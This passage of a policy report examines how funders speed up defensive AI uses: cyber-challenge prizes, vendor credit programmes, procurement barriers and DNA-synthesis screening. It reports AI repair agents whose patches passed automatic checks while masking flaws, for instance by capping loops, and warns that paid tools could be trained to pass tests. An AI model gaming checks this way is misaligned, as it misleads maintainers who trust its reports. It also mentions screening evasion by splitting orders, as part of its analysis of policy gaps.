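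Chin and colleagues built a common framework that lets such systems run without the contest's cloud. They moved the winning system onto it and found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them serious. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that the Open Source Security Foundation, which promotes the security of open-source software, adopted the framework in April 2026. By then, Team Atlanta had used it to find 25 flaws in 16 projects. FuzzingBrain, a small team that came fourth, has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects, according to Woeste. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of these and repaired 36.

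Getting companies to use the systems has been slower. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for teams that could show they had put their technology into critical infrastructure (The Record, *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*), but one person involved told Cybersecurity Dive that it had been "a bit difficult" to convince slower companies and industries. The biggest success so far is a project in which Trail of Bits and the US health department look for flaws in medical devices. Theori now sells a product, which *You Don't Need Mythos. You Need a System* (Becker and Martin, 2026) promotes as an alternative to waiting for Anthropic's most powerful model.

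DARPA announced the results in August 2025, eight months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. For most of that time, outsiders could not readily run the winning systems, so slow adoption used up much of the lead. The money for deployment was about a twentieth of the original prize fund. Spending a larger share on systems that outsiders could install, or on repairs that maintainers accepted, might have added more lead time than another million dollars for first place.

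Public release can also help attackers, who can download the systems and use an input that proves a flaw exists as a starting point for an attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think the benefit to defenders outweighs it. Their argument is more convincing when repairs reach users quickly.

### Writing the standard for an AI product

Forethought suggests that governments could make advance market commitments for helpful AI capabilities, perhaps with benchmarks as the standard. Besides a required score, a contract for the hospital repair tool would have to specify which kinds of program and flaw count, who runs the test, and how many false alarms are allowed. It would also have to limit computing costs, since a hospital gains little from a tool that can repair anything but costs $50,000 each time. Unlike a vaccine, which stays much the same after approval, the tool may get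 a new base model every few months, so the contract would also have to specify when it must pass the test again.

A fixed standard can also become too easy. Metaculus's bots almost matched its professional forecasters about a year earlier than it had projected, so a government that had promised to pay for that result would have paid for something that was about to happen anyway. A government could instead require a product to beat the best general model available on the day of the test by a stated margin, so that companies are paid only for what they add.

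Companies will build to whatever standard is set, and work that passes an automatic test may still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 planted flaws to two general repair agents, one of them Anthropic's Claude Code. They first checked automatically whether each patched program still built, no longer failed on the input that had exposed the flaw, and passed its functional tests. Two experts then read the patches that had passed and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the other agent's 57. Some patches hid a failure without fixing it, for instance by putting an arbitrary limit on a loop that should never have been endless. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along the edges.

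These agents were not competing for money. If a company earned $1,000 for every patch that passed, it would have good reason to train its tool to pass the checks, and the share of bad patches would probably rise. Careful checking is also expensive. Expert review took a person-week for each agent, while the AI models cost $120 for one and $222 for the other. According to Diecks, combining several systems and choosing the most promising patch reduces the problem of bad patches passing but does not remove it. He reports that 20 to 40 per cent of a larger set of 630 AI-written patches were wrong despite passing every automatic check.

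Paying for results can fail when AI makes submissions almost effortless to produce but people still have to check them. The project behind curl, a data-transfer program, used to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Chin and colleagues describe how it closed the scheme after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers.

A funder could withhold half the payment until maintainers had accepted a repair and kept it for six months. It could also keep the test flaws secret, have experts read a random sample of patches, and impose a heavy penalty for bad ones. Another safeguard is to have users pay part of the price, as countries did in the vaccine scheme. Kremer and colleagues explain that such payments stop donors from wasting money on a product that meets the specification but not the users' needs. If hospitals will not pay even $500 for a tool that has passed every test, the tests have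 probably missed something the hospitals need.

### Grants for work that is hard to specify

Grants are often the better choice where nobody can write a good test. IFP's 2025 proposals to the US government include a large programme for formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Formal verification is the strongest form of software defence, but it takes an enormous amount of work, and verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took five years. IFP wants the Defense Department, DARPA and the National Science Foundation to pay for datasets that match old code with specifications and proofs, research on adding proofs to existing systems, and trials in critical infrastructure.

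The dataset is a good candidate for push funding because a company that paid for it would share the benefit with its competitors, and so has little reason to start. The work also favours defenders, since attackers cannot exploit a type of flaw that a program has been proven not to have. The same AI skills might still help attackers analyse unverified programs.

IFP also proposes a "grand challenge" in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. It would combine prizes for new techniques with promises to buy methods that meet certain criteria, and defence and intelligence agencies would describe what they need. Pull funding seems riskier here because if a prize goes to the method that best explains a model's behaviour on a test, researchers may produce convincing explanations that are false. Some parts of the problem are easier to specify, such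 as detecting a back door that the judges have hidden in a model. Funders could use prizes for those and grants for the rest.

Another IFP proposal is a prize for enclosures that protect AI chips from tampering. Judging the entries would be less subjective, because the organisers can hire skilled attackers and see whether they get in.

Funders can also pay in stages. They might give ten teams $100,000 each for a prototype, then $1 million each to the two teams with the best results. This costs $3 million instead of the $11 million needed to fund all ten fully, and the funder can judge working software instead of promises. The AI Cyber Challenge similarly cut 42 teams to seven before its final. But each stage takes time, and by the end of a two-year programme, a general model may already outperform the tools it funded.

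### Knowing whether the money made a difference

Even when a grant produces a working tool, the funder does not know when the tool would have arrived without the grant. The same uncertainty applies to the vaccine commitment, but Kremer and colleagues argue that the vaccine was so cost-effective, at $83 per year of healthy life saved, that even a small chance of speeding it up justified the fund.

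The argument has a simple form. Let *q* be the chance that the money made a difference, *m* the number of months gained if it did, and *V*, as before, the value of an extra month with the application. The spending is worthwhile if

*q × m × V > cost*

Suppose a $4 million grant for a repair tool has a 25 per cent chance of making a difference, and would bring the tool forward by eight months if it did. The expected gain is two months, at $2 million a month. Spending the same $4 million to help hospitals install repairs might have an 80 per cent chance of making a difference, and gain five months if it did. The expected gain would then be four months, at $1 million a month. These numbers are invented, but they make the second grant better value however much an extra month is worth, provided it is worth the same in both cases. This calculation is more useful for comparing grants than for judging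 one alone, because almost any grant is justified if an extra month is worth enough.

The hard part is estimating *q*. If a funder has more good proposals than money, it can choose by lottery among those it rates about equally and later compare the winners with the losers. It can also track the applicants it rejected. Thirty-five teams in the AI Cyber Challenge did not reach the final, and if many of them had built similar systems anyway, the finalists would probably have done so too. The comparison would be inexact because the finalists were presumably stronger to begin with.

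In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a version of Claude Code released in the same month as the contest results correctly repaired 33 of the 63 planted flaws when given proof of each one. This suggests that roughly half of the repair ability DARPA was paying for was arriving in a general product anyway. But the contest systems repaired 16 flaws that neither general agent could, and they had to find most of the flaws themselves. In the more careful contest systems, 16 to 21 per cent of the patches were wrong, compared with 38 to 46 per cent for the general agents.

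DARPA could have learned this during the contest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that organisers of future competitions enter simple systems of their own as a baseline, so everyone can see what the teams have added. The researchers' own repair tests took $341 in model fees and two weeks of expert time, very little compared with a prize fund of $29.5 million.

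## Subsidised computing power

Finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge received free computing power as well as a chance at the prizes. Governments and AI companies also give it away without a contest, and in 2026 the companies did so on a much larger scale than before.

### Why computing power is a lever

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is unusually easy to govern because it comes from physical chips, whereas anyone who has a dataset or a trained model can copy it almost for free. Large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide. The owner of the chips can refuse access to them and measure how much each user consumes. A few companies also dominate key steps in making the chips. Sastry and colleagues consider directing computing power towards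 beneficial AI, though they disagree among themselves about which of the policies they describe are desirable.

How much computing power someone uses is easier to measure than what they use it for. A data centre's records may show that a customer used 10,000 chip-hours, but not whether the customer was repairing hospital software or attacking it. Some specialised AI systems also need little computing power, so withholding it cannot stop every dangerous use.

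Computing power helps after training too, because many AI applications do better when they can make more attempts. Suppose the repair tool has a 2 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw each time it examines a program. If the attempts are independent, the chance of finding the flaw in *n* attempts is

*1 − 0.98ⁿ*

If each attempt independently has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 64 per cent for 50 attempts, 87 per cent for 100 and 98 per cent for 200. The second hundred attempts cost as much as the first but add only 11 percentage points. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the gains probably shrink faster than this.

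Extra attempts are most useful when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. A software repair tool can run the program to see whether a suspected flaw is real, but a forecasting tool that makes 200 forecasts of next year's election cannot tell which one is right. It can average them, which helps less. Attackers can also buy more attempts, so a subsidy is most valuable to defenders who could not otherwise search their own systems as thoroughly as an attacker would.

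### Public computers, credits and a company's own chips

Governments mostly subsidise computing power through public research computers. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has led a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) since January 2024. Public agencies and companies contribute computers, data and access to models, and researchers submit proposals to use them. The UK's AI Research Resource includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and the Dawn supercomputer in Cambridge. The European Union's AI Factories give start-ups, smaller companies and researchers time on publicly funded supercomputers.

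These computers suit a university group that wants to train a forecasting model or study how an openly available model works. They are much less useful to a water company that needs the best model for finding software flaws, because the leading AI companies generally do not let outsiders run their models on other people's machines. A public computer does little to speed up protective uses if time on it goes to the best proposals in every field. A government would have to reserve some time for protective work, as the UK did in 2023 when it promised its new AI safety institute priority access.

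Credits are a prepaid allowance for using a company's models. They cover both the model and the computing power, so a defender can start without owning chips or training a model. The company that issues them chooses who qualifies and usually sets an expiry date.

A company can also do protective work on its own chips and give away the results. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which offers open-source projects regular free security scans. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software had already found 5,500 verified flaws since April, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Maintainers do not have to learn how to use the model, but they have to deal with its reports. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, says in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026)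 that the curl project rejected 19 of 34 published reports from OSS Scanner.

### The credit programmes of 2026

The first large programme was Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). They could use the credits to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations.

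StateScoop reported that Anthropic offered up to $15 million in credits to US state, local, tribal and territorial governments in June, and that California and Texas were early participants. Smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each, according to SC Media, and those responsible for power, water or transit could get more. If every recipient took $100,000, the $15 million would cover 150 governments, and the US has about 90,000 local governments.

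The $35 million Defender Advantage Fund followed in August. It also consists of credits, for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) lists three kinds of work the fund will support: fixing flaws in widely used projects, automating scanning and repair in ways other projects can copy, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to begin with a few large pilot grants to learn what works, and had not yet named the recipients.

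OpenAI's programme is nearly seven times as large as those three combined. In September the company committed $1 billion to help "frontline defenders" use Daybreak, which gives vetted defenders AI models for security work. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. They can use the models to review old code, investigate suspicious activity, and develop and test repairs. OpenAI started in the United States and planned to include partner countries within weeks. *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that expressing interest guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

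It is unclear how much of OpenAI's $1 billion will pay for anything other than credits. OpenAI's announcement describes the money in one place as covering access, training, technical support and partnerships, and in another as covering subsidised access alone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* calls it credit for OpenAI's own products. A small utility that has never used such a model would benefit much more from a tenth of the money being spent on training than from all of it being spent on access.

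OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes a smaller offer, a 50 per cent discount on usage for every level of US government from October 2026 to the end of 2028. On 1 December, OpenAI (2026) and AWS announced another smaller offer of up to $25 million in AWS credits for essential services. The credits are worth up to $50,000 per customer and expire on 31 March 2027.

Little is known about how much of this money defenders had used by December 2026. OpenAI wants them to use the whole billion within six months, by early March 2027, but does not appear to have published a running total. When it announced the programme, 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had access to Daybreak. To use up the billion on their own, they would have to spend an average of $500,000 each in credits over the six months. If OpenAI gave each organisation $100,000, as Anthropic does for smaller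 governments, it would need 10,000 recipients.

### What a billion dollars buys

AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually a short word or part of a longer one. At $10 per million tokens, $1 billion buys 100 trillion tokens. Output tokens, which the model writes, usually cost more than input tokens, which it reads. For use beyond the credits, Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. According to mythos.one, a personal website, the later Claude Mythos 5.1 costs $10 for input and $50 for output.

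NATO's core institutions have used up to 300 billion tokens in a month through Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. The table shows how many organisations could work at that peak rate for six months, assuming that nine tokens in ten are input.

| Price per million tokens | Average price | Tokens for $1 billion | Users at NATO's peak rate for six months |
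|---|---|---|---|
| $10 for all tokens | $10 | 100 trillion | 56 |
| Mythos 5.1: $10 input, $50 output | $14 | 71 trillion | 40 |
| Mythos Preview: $25 input, $125 output | $35 | 29 trillion | 16 |

The last two rows use Anthropic's prices, and OpenAI's prices for Daybreak may differ. NATO's total may also include text that its tools sent to the model repeatedly, and companies often charge less for repeated text.

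If a program has a million lines of code, each about ten tokens long, and the repair tool goes through it 100 times, the tool uses about a billion tokens. That costs $14,000 at the price in the middle row, so the billion dollars would pay for about 71,000 such searches. Many small utilities could have all the software they control examined for much less than $500,000.

The price of Anthropic's strongest cyber models fell by 60 per cent in about five months, if mythos.one is right. A defender that saved its credits until September could have bought two and a half times as many tokens as in April. But it would have left its flaws unfixed for five more months, so OpenAI's six-month target makes sense even though the same credits may buy more work later.

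### What share of the problem this solves

Credits pay for finding flaws and drafting repairs, but somebody still has to check the results and install the repairs, often on equipment that cannot simply be switched off. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) points out that critical services have long been short of staff and time as well as money.

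Let *C* be the value of a utility's credits and *k* the cost in credits of finding and drafting one repair. Let *H* be the hours its staff can spare and *h* the hours needed to check and install one repair. The number of repairs it completes is

*R = the smaller of C / k and H / h*

Suppose the utility has $20,000 of credits, each repair uses $100 of them, and its only technician can spare 100 hours in six months. The credits would pay for 200 repairs, but if each takes five hours to check and install, the technician will finish only 20. The other nine-tenths of the credits will either go unused or produce warnings that nobody has time to read, and doubling the credits would not increase the number of repairs. If the utility could exchange half its credits for $10,000 in cash and hire help at $50 an hour, it would have 300 hours of labour, enough for 60 repairs.

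These numbers are invented, but Project Glasswing seems to have run into a similar limit. VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by November 2026, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, the number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000 and the number of fixes by 15. The real number of fixes may be higher if the records are behind. Still, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not have enough people to validate its findings. If a company with its own security researchers has this problem, a small town's water department will probably have it too.

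Computing power is still expensive at the search stage, and a volunteer-run open-source project could not have paid what a finalist in the AI Cyber Challenge spent on it. Credits can solve most of the problem for an experienced team that lacks only money for the model, but they may do very little for a utility with one part-time technician.

Companies have started to offer expert help along with the credits. OpenAI is working on a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps thousands of American public bodies with cybersecurity. The pilot combines access to Daybreak with training and hands-on assistance. Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program sends engineers to the organisations that protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. Engineers are harder to supply in large numbers than tokens, so these programmes will probably grow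 more slowly than the credits.

### Why credits are worth less than cash

Credits are less useful to a recipient than cash because it can spend them only on the issuing company's products, not on whatever it lacks most. Giving $1 billion in credits also costs the company less than giving $1 billion in cash. If a dollar's worth of tokens costs OpenAI 40 cents to supply, the programme costs it $400 million. The lower cost makes it easier for a company to be generous, but the headline figure exaggerates both what the company gives up and what recipients gain.

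Expiry dates reduce the value further. Hospitals and ministries in the earlier worked example needed nine months to adopt a new tool. A ministry that slow would miss OpenAI's six-month period entirely, and the AWS credits expire only four months after their announcement. Credits with deadlines favour organisations that already have an account, a lawyer who has approved the contract and an engineer who knows how to use them. Discounts, even of half the price, don't help a town that has no money for AI.

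Free access can also tie an organisation to one supplier. Its staff learn that supplier's tools and build their procedures around them, so changing later is expensive. OpenAI has waived its usual fee of $15 per user per month for American governments until the end of 2028. If the fee then returned, an agency with 10,000 users would have to pay $1.8 million a year or retrain its staff on another supplier's tools. NATO's communications agency plans to use its records of token consumption to compare competing products and decide what to buy, according to Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026). An agency could also use more than one supplier from the start. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the EU's computer emergency team used several companies' models to review 27 software projects.

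Some recipients would have paid for the work themselves. Apple and JPMorganChase can easily afford to scan their own software, so they mainly gained early access to the model from Project Glasswing. If the partners would have bought $60 million of usage anyway, the $100 million in credits paid for only $40 million of additional work. OpenAI's focus on organisations with small budgets should mean that more of its spending goes to work that would not otherwise be done. But even a poor recipient may cut its own budget in response, as when a town accepts the credits and spends the $50,000 it had set aside for security software on roads.

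A recipient might also use the computing power for something else. This is a particular problem on public research computers, where a team that wins time for a defensive project could train an unrelated model. A company can monitor how customers use its credits, though customers may not want it to read their confidential code. Supplying a finished result instead of computing power makes such misuse harder. Some products that run on Claude Mythos 5 return only a suggested repair or a security alert, so the user cannot ask the model for an attack. But defenders cannot adapt such a product to a problem its designers did not foresee.

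### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

Companies also make promises about their own chips, and outsiders find these promises especially hard to check. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence, which means making sure that it would do what people intend. It set up a team for this under co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike.

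Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that it had never come close to receiving 20 per cent. The pledge had three years left to run, so even if the report is accurate, OpenAI might still have been able to keep it. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would settle the question.

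The wording of OpenAI's pledge made it unclear what would count as keeping it. Suppose OpenAI's computing capacity doubled every year, from 1 unit in the first year to 8 in the fourth, for a total of 15 units. If the pledge meant a fifth of the original capacity in each of the four years, alignment would get 0.8 units, or about 5 per cent of the total. If it meant a fifth of one year's original capacity spread over the whole period, alignment would get 0.2 units, or just over 1 per cent. Many people probably understood it as a fifth of all the capacity over the four years, which would be 3 units, 15 times as much as under the least generous reading.

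Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the commitment in August 2024 as allocating at least 20 per cent of computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". Those efforts could include filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT, which OpenAI needs to do anyway to sell its products. OpenAI could therefore meet the restated commitment without giving any more computing power to the research it had originally promised to support.

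For outsiders to be able to check its promise, the company would have to commit to a number of chip-hours for each year and define which work counts. An independent auditor could then confirm the amount from the company's records while the research stayed private. The auditor could also examine a sample of the projects, though deciding whether each one counts as alignment research would still take judgment. The $1 billion for frontline defenders would be easier to audit, because OpenAI already has to track each customer's credits. By March 2027 it could publish how much each type of organisation had used, how much had gone to training and support, and how many repairs the recipients had installed.

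## Government purchasing and the barriers to adoption

A hospital can't use free credits for a tool until its lawyers have approved it. In the earlier worked example, adoption took nine of the defenders' twelve months. Governments can shorten that delay by buying protective tools, speeding up their own approvals and changing the rules that hold back other users.

### What a large first buyer changes

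Unlike an advance market commitment, ordinary purchasing gets an existing product into use. A large first order also lowers the seller's risk. Suppose the repair tool's maker must spend $500,000 to pass a government security review. A single agency paying $100,000 a year hardly justifies that expense. If 20 such agencies accept the same review, the cost falls to $25,000 per agency, a quarter of each one's annual payment.

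A large buyer also influences what the product does. If a health ministry requires every repair to come with a test showing that the flaw is gone, the seller will probably include the test in the version it sells to private hospitals. Smaller buyers can copy the ministry's contract instead of writing their own, although a badly chosen requirement would spread just as easily. The ministry's staff also learn to run the tool and recognise its mistakes, and can teach other public bodies.

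### From a requirement to a working tool

The table divides the nine months of the worked example into five steps. The durations are invented.

| Step | What the public body does | Slow route | Faster route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Decides what the tool must do and who is responsible for it | 1 month | 1 month |
| Security approval | Checks how the tool handles and protects data | 3 months | 1 month, by reusing another agency's approval |
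| Contract | Compares bids and agrees terms | 3 months | 1 month, by ordering through a shared contract |
| Integration | Connects the tool to its own systems | 1 month | 1 month |
| Training | Teaches staff to use the tool | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total | | 9 months | 5 months |

Even the slow route works only if the agency already has the money. US agencies start drafting their budgets 18 months before the financial year begins, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which draws on government records and interviews with technologists from eight agencies. So an official may have to request money for a tool before anyone has trained the model it will run on. The Technology Modernization Fund, which finances computing projects across government, is more flexible, but applicants have to write detailed plans and usually repay the money.

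Security approval is a particular problem for AI because officials designed the process for software that rarely changes. Cloud services go through FedRAMP, a government-wide security review, and each agency also grants its own authorisation to operate. A major change usually triggers a new assessment. If that takes six months and a better base model appears every four months, the agency will never run the newest one. A reform called FedRAMP 20x aims to speed up the review and drop the rule that an agency must sponsor each seller.

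Agencies can buy faster when they share contracts. The US government's OneGov scheme negotiates software prices once so that each agency doesn't have to. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) also recommends standard terms for AI contracts and a fast track for systems that officials have already vetted. In Britain, the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, lets public bodies design their own competitive procedure, so a public hospital could ask bidders to fix some sample flaws before it picks a winner.

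Delays continue once the tool is in use. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a US agency needs advance approval for many surveys and forms, and getting it can take six to nine months. A health agency that wanted to ask private hospitals which repairs had failed might get permission only after the tool's developers had moved to another model. Agencies are also short of people who understand the tools. Of the more than 56,000 advertisements they have posted for technical jobs since 2016, just under 3 per cent mentioned AI.

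### How far government lags behind business

US agencies reported 710 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025. Of the 2025 uses with a stated stage of development, nearly 60 per cent were still pilots or at an earlier stage. The 11 small agencies that took part reported only 60 uses in total. The counts are rough, because agencies disagree about what to include and some listed ordinary statistical software. The counts also exclude the Defense Department, which does not have to report.

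Vaintrob found that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and that public-sector professionals said they used AI less than most Americans did. Both figures predate the rapid growth of 2025, and job advertisements measure hiring rather than use. Government probably still lags behind business, but these figures are not enough to tell by how many months.

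Even a constant delay in adopting AI leads to a wider gap in ability as models improve. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every four months, an agency that is always a year behind business will have tools that handle tasks only an eighth as long. When the agency's tools can manage one-hour tasks, those used by business can manage eight-hour tasks, a difference of seven hours. A year later, the difference is 56 hours.

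Vaintrob argues that this gap is a risk. A regulator without modern tools may be unable to follow what AI companies and their systems are doing, or to respond quickly enough in an emergency. Companies that use AI well could also gain political influence through their profits and AI-assisted lobbying. Power within government could shift toward the Defense Department, since it held 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts. An agency that delays adoption may also have to rush it after a crisis, with less time for testing.

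The last reason is the strongest argument for starting now, because an agency can learn from small mistakes only if it begins before the emergency. Vaintrob also suggests preparing teams of AI experts whom the government could borrow in a crisis. A reader of *The AI Adoption Gap* replied that officials would still have to approve and buy whatever the experts brought, and train staff to use it. The teams would be much more useful if agencies arranged the contracts and security clearances in advance. Better tools would not fix every weakness, and Vaintrob accepts that poor judgment and political polarisation also limit how well a government responds.

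### Errors and dependence on suppliers

When a public body makes a mistake, the people it harms usually cannot switch to another provider. Dutch tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly based on automated risk scores, and the scandal contributed to the fall of the government, according to Brookings. Australia's welfare agency used an automated calculation to demand payment of debts that people did not owe. For over 85 per cent of the high-impact AI uses in operation in 2025, American agencies left out some of the required information about how they limit the risks.

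A tool that proposes software repairs is less dangerous than one that decides who gets benefits, though a bad repair could still shut down a hospital's records. Vaintrob therefore wants stricter checks where the stakes are higher. Cumbersome safeguards can add to the danger if they give a false impression of safety or if agencies drop them in a crisis.

Dependence on suppliers is harder to manage. Contractors helped to develop 72 per cent of the fully deployed AI uses for which US agencies disclosed who developed them. An agency with few experts may overpay or fail to notice that a product has become worse. It may also be reluctant to confront a company that it both regulates and relies on. Vaintrob discusses these dangers in *The AI Adoption Gap*, but one reader thought the proposals needed a fuller account of what could go wrong as governments came to depend on AI.

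### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a contract dispute disrupted the US military's use of Claude, a leading AI model made by Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. In March the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the designation let the government forbid contractors to use the company's products.

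Anthropic challenged the two designations separately. In August a California court ruled that one was invalid and unconstitutionally punished the company for its public statements. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would change Claude to stop it doing work the military considered necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the ruling covers Defense Department work and does not ban Claude across the government.

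Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

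A military has good reason to worry about a supplier that can alter a tool it depends on. But the designation shows that a large buyer can use its purchasing power against safeguards. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to such a designation. They also pointed out that the Pentagon still wanted Anthropic's Mythos model for its cybersecurity abilities.

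Protective applications should avoid relying on one base model. If a defence contractor's repair tool runs only on Claude, the contractor may have to rebuild it just when it is needed. The government could require sellers to test their tools on at least two companies' models and to give notice before changing either one. Testing on a second model costs much less than replacing a tool in a hurry.

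### Other ways to shorten the adoption lag

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product with real users under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes. A health regulator might let three hospitals run the repair tool for six months and then publish the results, so that other hospitals don't have to repeat the tests. A sandbox helps when the obstacle is uncertainty about the rules, but it does little for a hospital that has nobody to install the repairs.

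Governments can also offer tax relief to the private operators of power grids and other infrastructure. Suppose a tool costs an operator $100,000, including staff time, and the government refunds a quarter of that through a tax credit. If ten operators claim the credit and eight would have bought the tool anyway, the government spends $250,000 to gain two additional users, or $125,000 each. Buying the tool outright for those two would have cost $200,000, but the government would have needed to know which two they were. An ordinary tax credit also doesn't help a town water department that pays no income tax, so operators like that need a grant or hands-on help.

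Liability rules can encourage or discourage adoption. An operator may not install an AI-written repair if it expects more blame for a failed repair than for an unfixed flaw. A law could protect operators that tested the repair and kept a way to reverse it, while holding those that ignored a serious warning liable for the damage. Protecting every use of AI would remove this incentive to test. A White House task force recently made recommendations on liability for cyberattacks, according to Newsroom America.

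Some barriers to adoption come from poor design or a lack of trust, and Forethought suggests addressing them with better interfaces, privacy technology and a trusted brand. For example, a hospital may refuse to send its code to an AI company if the files contain patients' details. Software that removes those details first, or a version of the tool that runs inside the hospital's own network, could resolve the objection without any improvement in the AI.

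Trust matters to the public as well. In a survey of more than 13,000 American air travellers, views of airport security improved because officers communicated better, not because face recognition had shortened the queues. Public bodies may therefore win more support for an AI tool if it frees staff to spend time with people.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

In biological defence, for example, the AI may account for little of the delay. Laboratories order synthetic DNA from companies that make it to specification. These companies can screen each order by comparing the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and by checking who the customer is. An AI model might help somebody design a virus, but that person would still need the physical material.

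Companies have had screening software since the mid-2000s, but its use was voluntary (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In 2024 the US government announced that researchers with federal life-sciences funding would have to buy from companies that screen. An executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace that framework. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will not be in full force until October 2027, 29 months after the order, a delay that no advance in AI would have shortened.

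*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a new policy that works through purchasing. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must check its customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that such software has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution.

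This gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen, and the reason is stronger for those that sell more to federally funded laboratories. Suppose certification costs $300,000 a year and a supplier makes a 20 per cent profit on sales. If these laboratories buy $4 million of DNA from it a year, it earns $800,000 from them and will pay for certification. If they buy only $500,000, it earns $100,000 and will probably give up those customers. A supplier that sells only to private buyers has no reason to pay, because the policy does not cover them.

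Biosecurity researchers quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) welcomed the policy but found other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that a malicious buyer could avoid the 50-letter threshold by splitting an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rule does not cover the many benchtop machines already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would have enough money for so much work in so little time.

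Targets from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio show how much such gaps could matter. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those recognised a dangerous order, a randomly chosen supplier would stop it 72 per cent of the time. Somebody who tried three suppliers at random would have a 63 per cent chance of getting past at least one, if nobody acted on the refusals. The new duty to report suspicious orders is therefore almost as important as screening. Sentinel Bio also wants to keep buyers from finding out which suppliers are lax, since a buyer who knew could go straight to one of them.

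A law requiring synthesis screening could cover the whole American market. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of DNA companies, among those who called for one in June. Both chambers of Congress have bipartisan bills, and NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress.

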